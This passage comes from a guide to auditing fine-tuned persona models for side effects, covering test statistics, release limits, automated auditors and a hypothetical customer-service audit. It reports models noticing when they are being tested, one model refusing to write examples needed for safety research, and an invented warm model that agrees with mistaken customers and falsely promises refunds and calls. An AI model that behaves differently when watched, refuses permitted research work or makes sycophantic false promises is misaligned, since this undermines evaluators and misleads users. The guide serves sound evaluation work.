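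Testing many behaviors raises the risk of false alarms. If a team tests 20 behaviors at the 5% level and none has changed, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so the team tests each behavior at the 0.25% level. This raises z_α to 3.02 and the number of questions needed to about 1,300. If the team applies the correction but keeps 690 questions, its power falls from 80% to about 41%.

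A developer can reduce the amount of testing by using the 5% significance level as a first screen and then retesting only the flagged behaviors on new prompts. A false alarm will probably disappear in the second test, while a large real effect should remain.

Giving both models the same questions reduces the number needed. If b is the share of answers that change from right to wrong and c the share that change from wrong to right, the approximate number is

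$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2\,(b+c)}{(b-c)^2}$$

For example, the error rate rises from 10% to 15% if 7% of answers get worse and 2% get better. Detecting this takes about 280 questions, or 540 with the correction for 20 behaviors. If the two models' errors were unrelated, 13.5% of answers would get worse and 8.5% would get better, and the team would again need about 690 questions without the correction. Pairing saves the most questions when fine-tuning leaves most answers unchanged. A small pilot can estimate both shares, b and c.

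In these calculations, different versions of a question count as one question, because a model that gets one version wrong will often get the others wrong too. If a team asks 300 questions in four versions each, it has 1,200 answers but only 300 independent questions.

### Set limits before testing

A release limit is the largest deterioration the team will accept in a behavior. The team should set it before seeing any results, when people are less tempted to excuse a model that everyone likes. Limits can differ between behaviors, since an extra refused request usually matters less than an extra piece of dangerous medical advice.

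A check that flags only statistically significant changes can miss serious side effects when the test set is small. In the August card, OpenAI describes GPT-5.6 Sol as comparable to its predecessor on extremist content because the difference was not significant, although the share of unsafe answers rose from 5.7% to 9.4%. The published scores for this category are all consistent with a set of only 53 conversations, which would mean that unsafe answers rose from three to five. The number would have to reach at least nine to be significant in a paired test at the 5% level, so the result is compatible with either no change or a serious one.

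A better rule uses the 95% confidence interval for the change, which is the range of values reasonably compatible with the data:

- If the whole interval is below the limit, the model passes.
- If the measured change is above the limit, the model fails.
- Otherwise, the team tests more prompts.

Stricter limits require larger tests. Suppose training has no real effect on a behavior, but 9% of answers still change. A developer would need about 785 questions to show that any rise in the behavior is below three percentage points, and about 7,100 to show that it is below one point. A one-point limit is more practical for rare behaviors, where fewer answers change.

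This rule doesn't need a Bonferroni correction to protect against a bad release, because the model has to pass every test. But the more tests there are, the more likely a good model is to fail one by chance, so the team should plan for some retesting.

The limits should apply to the persona model's change from the original, without subtracting the control, which only helps the team find the cause.

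### Search for changes nobody expected

A fixed panel of tests can find only the side effects that someone thought to include. Anthropic argues that models have far more possible behaviors than researchers can test by hand. Developers can also use automated auditing tools, in which one language model searches another's behavior.

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, is an open-source tool of this kind. An auditor model receives a short scenario description and talks with the model under test, and a judge model scores the transcript. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and measures to make it harder for models to notice that they are being tested. In May 2026, Anthropic handed the project to Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the new version 3.0 separates the auditor from the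 model under test, so researchers can adjust each independently.

The Sonnet 5 card describes a large audit in which Anthropic ran about 1,450 scenarios twice for each model. The auditor could play the user, write the system prompt, invent tools and their results, and go back to try a different approach. The judge then scored every transcript on several dozen behaviors.

A small team could run a few hundred scenarios on the original, the control and the persona model, then compare the scores. It should use the same auditor and judge for all three. Anthropic changed its auditor before testing Sonnet 5 and could no longer compare those results with its earlier Mythos 5 results.

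Average scores can hide a rare problem. If a behavior's score rises from 1 to 8 in 20 of 2,900 sessions, the average rises by only 0.05. The team should read the transcripts with the highest scores for each behavior. An auditor that searches for bad behavior doesn't show how often ordinary users would encounter it, so when the team finds something worrying, it can write a fixed test for that behavior and run it on new prompts. Bloom, another open tool from Anthropic, generates tests for a trait the researcher names.

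Models may also behave differently when they detect a possible test. Sonnet 5 showed clear signs of detecting a possible test in about 6% of audit transcripts, mostly in the most extreme scenarios. This problem probably affects ordinary-looking customer conversations less.

### Compare the words

Comparing word frequencies takes much less compute and can reveal habits that a judge misses. The team gives both models the same prompts, counts how many answers contain each word, and ranks the words by how much their frequency changed. Counting answers instead of total uses keeps one repetitive answer from distorting the result.

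The comparison should rank every word, so that finding a verbal habit doesn't depend on someone happening to notice it. When OpenAI first investigated verbal tics in GPT-5.1, it checked "goblin" and "gremlin" because a safety researcher had noticed them and asked to include them.

Comparing word frequencies requires a lot of text. Suppose a word appears in 12 of the original model's answers and 33 of the persona model's. That is a 175% increase, the same as the rise in "goblin" after GPT-5.1, and it would be strong evidence of a change if the team had chosen that one word in advance. But if the team compares 20,000 words, chance could produce dozens of differences that large. With about two and a half times as many answers, an increase of this size would be statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction.

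Someone still has to read the answers to interpret the ranking. OpenAI found that most of its models' uses of "frog" were legitimate.

### Screen with persona vectors

If the team has access to the model's activations, it can use persona vectors to check many traits without writing a full test for each. It runs the original and persona models on the same texts, averages their activations, and calculates

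$$s = \frac{(\bar h_{\text{persona}}-\bar h_{\text{original}})\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

where v is the persona vector for a trait such as sycophancy. A large positive s suggests that training moved the model toward the trait. Comparing s with the same measurement for the control shows how much of the movement comes from the procedure. Once the vectors exist, each new model needs only one set of activations for all the traits, so the team can check every saved version and run the full panel on the few that look most promising.

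Finding the vectors takes more compute. Zeng and colleagues estimate that a full sweep of layers and steering strengths takes about 10 GPU-hours per trait, or 200 for 20 traits. A screen takes less because it doesn't require testing every steering strength.

The method also fails for some traits. For example, gpt-oss-20b refused to write the "evil" examples needed to calculate the vector for that trait, so Zeng and colleagues had to use one from a fine-tuned version of the model. Like the fixed panel, persona vectors cover only traits that someone has named.

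A small shift along one persona vector doesn't mean that related behavior stayed the same. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, refusals changed greatly while the trait the vector represented hardly moved. Persona vectors are useful for deciding what to test first, but developers should still test related behavior when the shift is small.

### Read answers and keep watching

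Someone on the team should read a random sample of the persona model's answers next to the original's, preferably without knowing which is which. Reading 150 answers gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a behavior that occurs in 2% of them. The GPT-4o testers' vague unease proved more informative than the scores, so a reader who thinks something seems wrong should be able to delay the release until the team has investigated.

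The team can first release the model to a small share of users and compare them with users who still have the original. It should measure errors, broken rules and complaints as well as approval. It also needs to decide in advance when it would withdraw the model, and keep the original ready to restore. With users' permission, the team can score a random sample of real conversations every week, using the same judge. Some of these conversations should become new test prompts, because users will ask for things the team didn't expect.

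### A worked audit

A hypothetical company that sells home appliances wants to make its customer-service model warmer. All the numbers in this example are invented. The company trains three warm models and three controls, and names the first warm model as the candidate for release. Each test uses 1,000 prompts, except the programming test, which has only 300 tasks where the model writes code to look up orders. The seven models, including the original, produce about 58,000 answers in total.

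People find the candidate friendlier than the original in 84% of comparisons, so the training worked. The table shows the other results as percentages, and higher is worse. The control column is the average of the three controls, and the rise is the candidate's score minus the original's, with a 95% interval.

| Behavior | Original | Control | Warm | Rise | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
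| Wrong answers, plain question | 10.0 | 10.5 | 11.0 | 1.0 (−0.4 to 2.4) | 3 | Pass |
| Wrong answers, sad customer | 11.0 | 11.5 | 15.0 | 4.0 (2.2 to 5.8) | 3 | Fail |
| Wrong answers, mistaken customer | 16.0 | 17.0 | 25.0 | 9.0 (6.7 to 11.3) | 3 | Fail |
| Rejects a customer's correct claim | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 (−1.9 to −0.1) | 2 | Pass |
| Promises a refund against policy | 4.0 | 4.2 | 9.0 | 5.0 (3.5 to 6.5) | 1 | Fail |
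| Answers harmful requests | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 0.1 (−0.6 to 0.8) | 1 | Pass |
| Refuses harmless requests | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | −2.0 (−3.2 to −0.8) | 2 | Pass |
| Writes code that fails | 20.0 | 23.0 | 23.0 | 3.0 (−0.4 to 6.4) | 4 | Unclear |
| Errors in general knowledge | 25.0 | 25.5 | 25.5 | 0.5 (−1.2 to 2.2) | 3 | Pass |

The company doesn't release this model. If it had tested only plain questions, refusals and general knowledge, it would have found nothing wrong.

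The controls barely changed on the three failed tests, so the warm examples are the likely cause. Errors with mistaken customers also rose by 7 and 10 points in the other two warm models, so the candidate's result wasn't just chance. Stopping training halfway would still have left a 6-point rise, which is too high. On code, the controls got worse by the same amount as the candidate, so the training procedure is probably the cause, perhaps because the data contained no code.

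The word comparison shows that "manager" appears in far more of the candidate's answers than the original's. The team reads 150 answers and finds four in which the model promises an upset customer that a manager will call, which it cannot arrange. The company had set no limit for false promises, but it treats them as a reason to block the release and adds a test for them, with a limit of one point.

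For the second version, the company keeps the warm examples and adds others in which the assistant kindly corrects a customer, declines a refund or admits that it can't arrange a call. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on warm but honest disagreement, but leave open whether it works. The company also adds some code to the training data, retrains the model and repeats the whole panel on new prompts, this time with 1,200 programming tasks. The next table shows the tests that caused concern, plus the one that the new examples were most likely to make worse.

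| Behavior | Rise over the original | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, sad customer | 1.0 (−0.4 to 2.4) | 3 | Pass |
| Wrong answers, mistaken customer | 1.0 (−0.5 to 2.5) | 3 | Pass |
| Rejects a customer's correct claim | 0.8 (−0.2 to 1.8) | 2 | Pass |
| Promises a refund against policy | 0.2 (−0.5 to 0.9) | 1 | Pass |
| Promises a call from a manager | 0.1 (−0.2 to 0.4) | 1 | Pass |
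| Writes code that fails | 2.0 (0.4 to 3.6) | 4 | Pass |

The remaining tests also pass. The model is a little less warm than the first version, but people still find it friendlier than the original in 77% of comparisons. Its code is probably slightly worse than the original's, because the interval for the difference doesn't include zero, but the company had decided in advance that it could accept a loss of this size.

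The company releases the second version to 5% of its customers for two weeks and mentions the weaker code in its release notes. It will restore the original if the rate of improper refund promises rises more than one percentage point above the rate for other customers, or if its staff find a serious problem that none of the tests measured.
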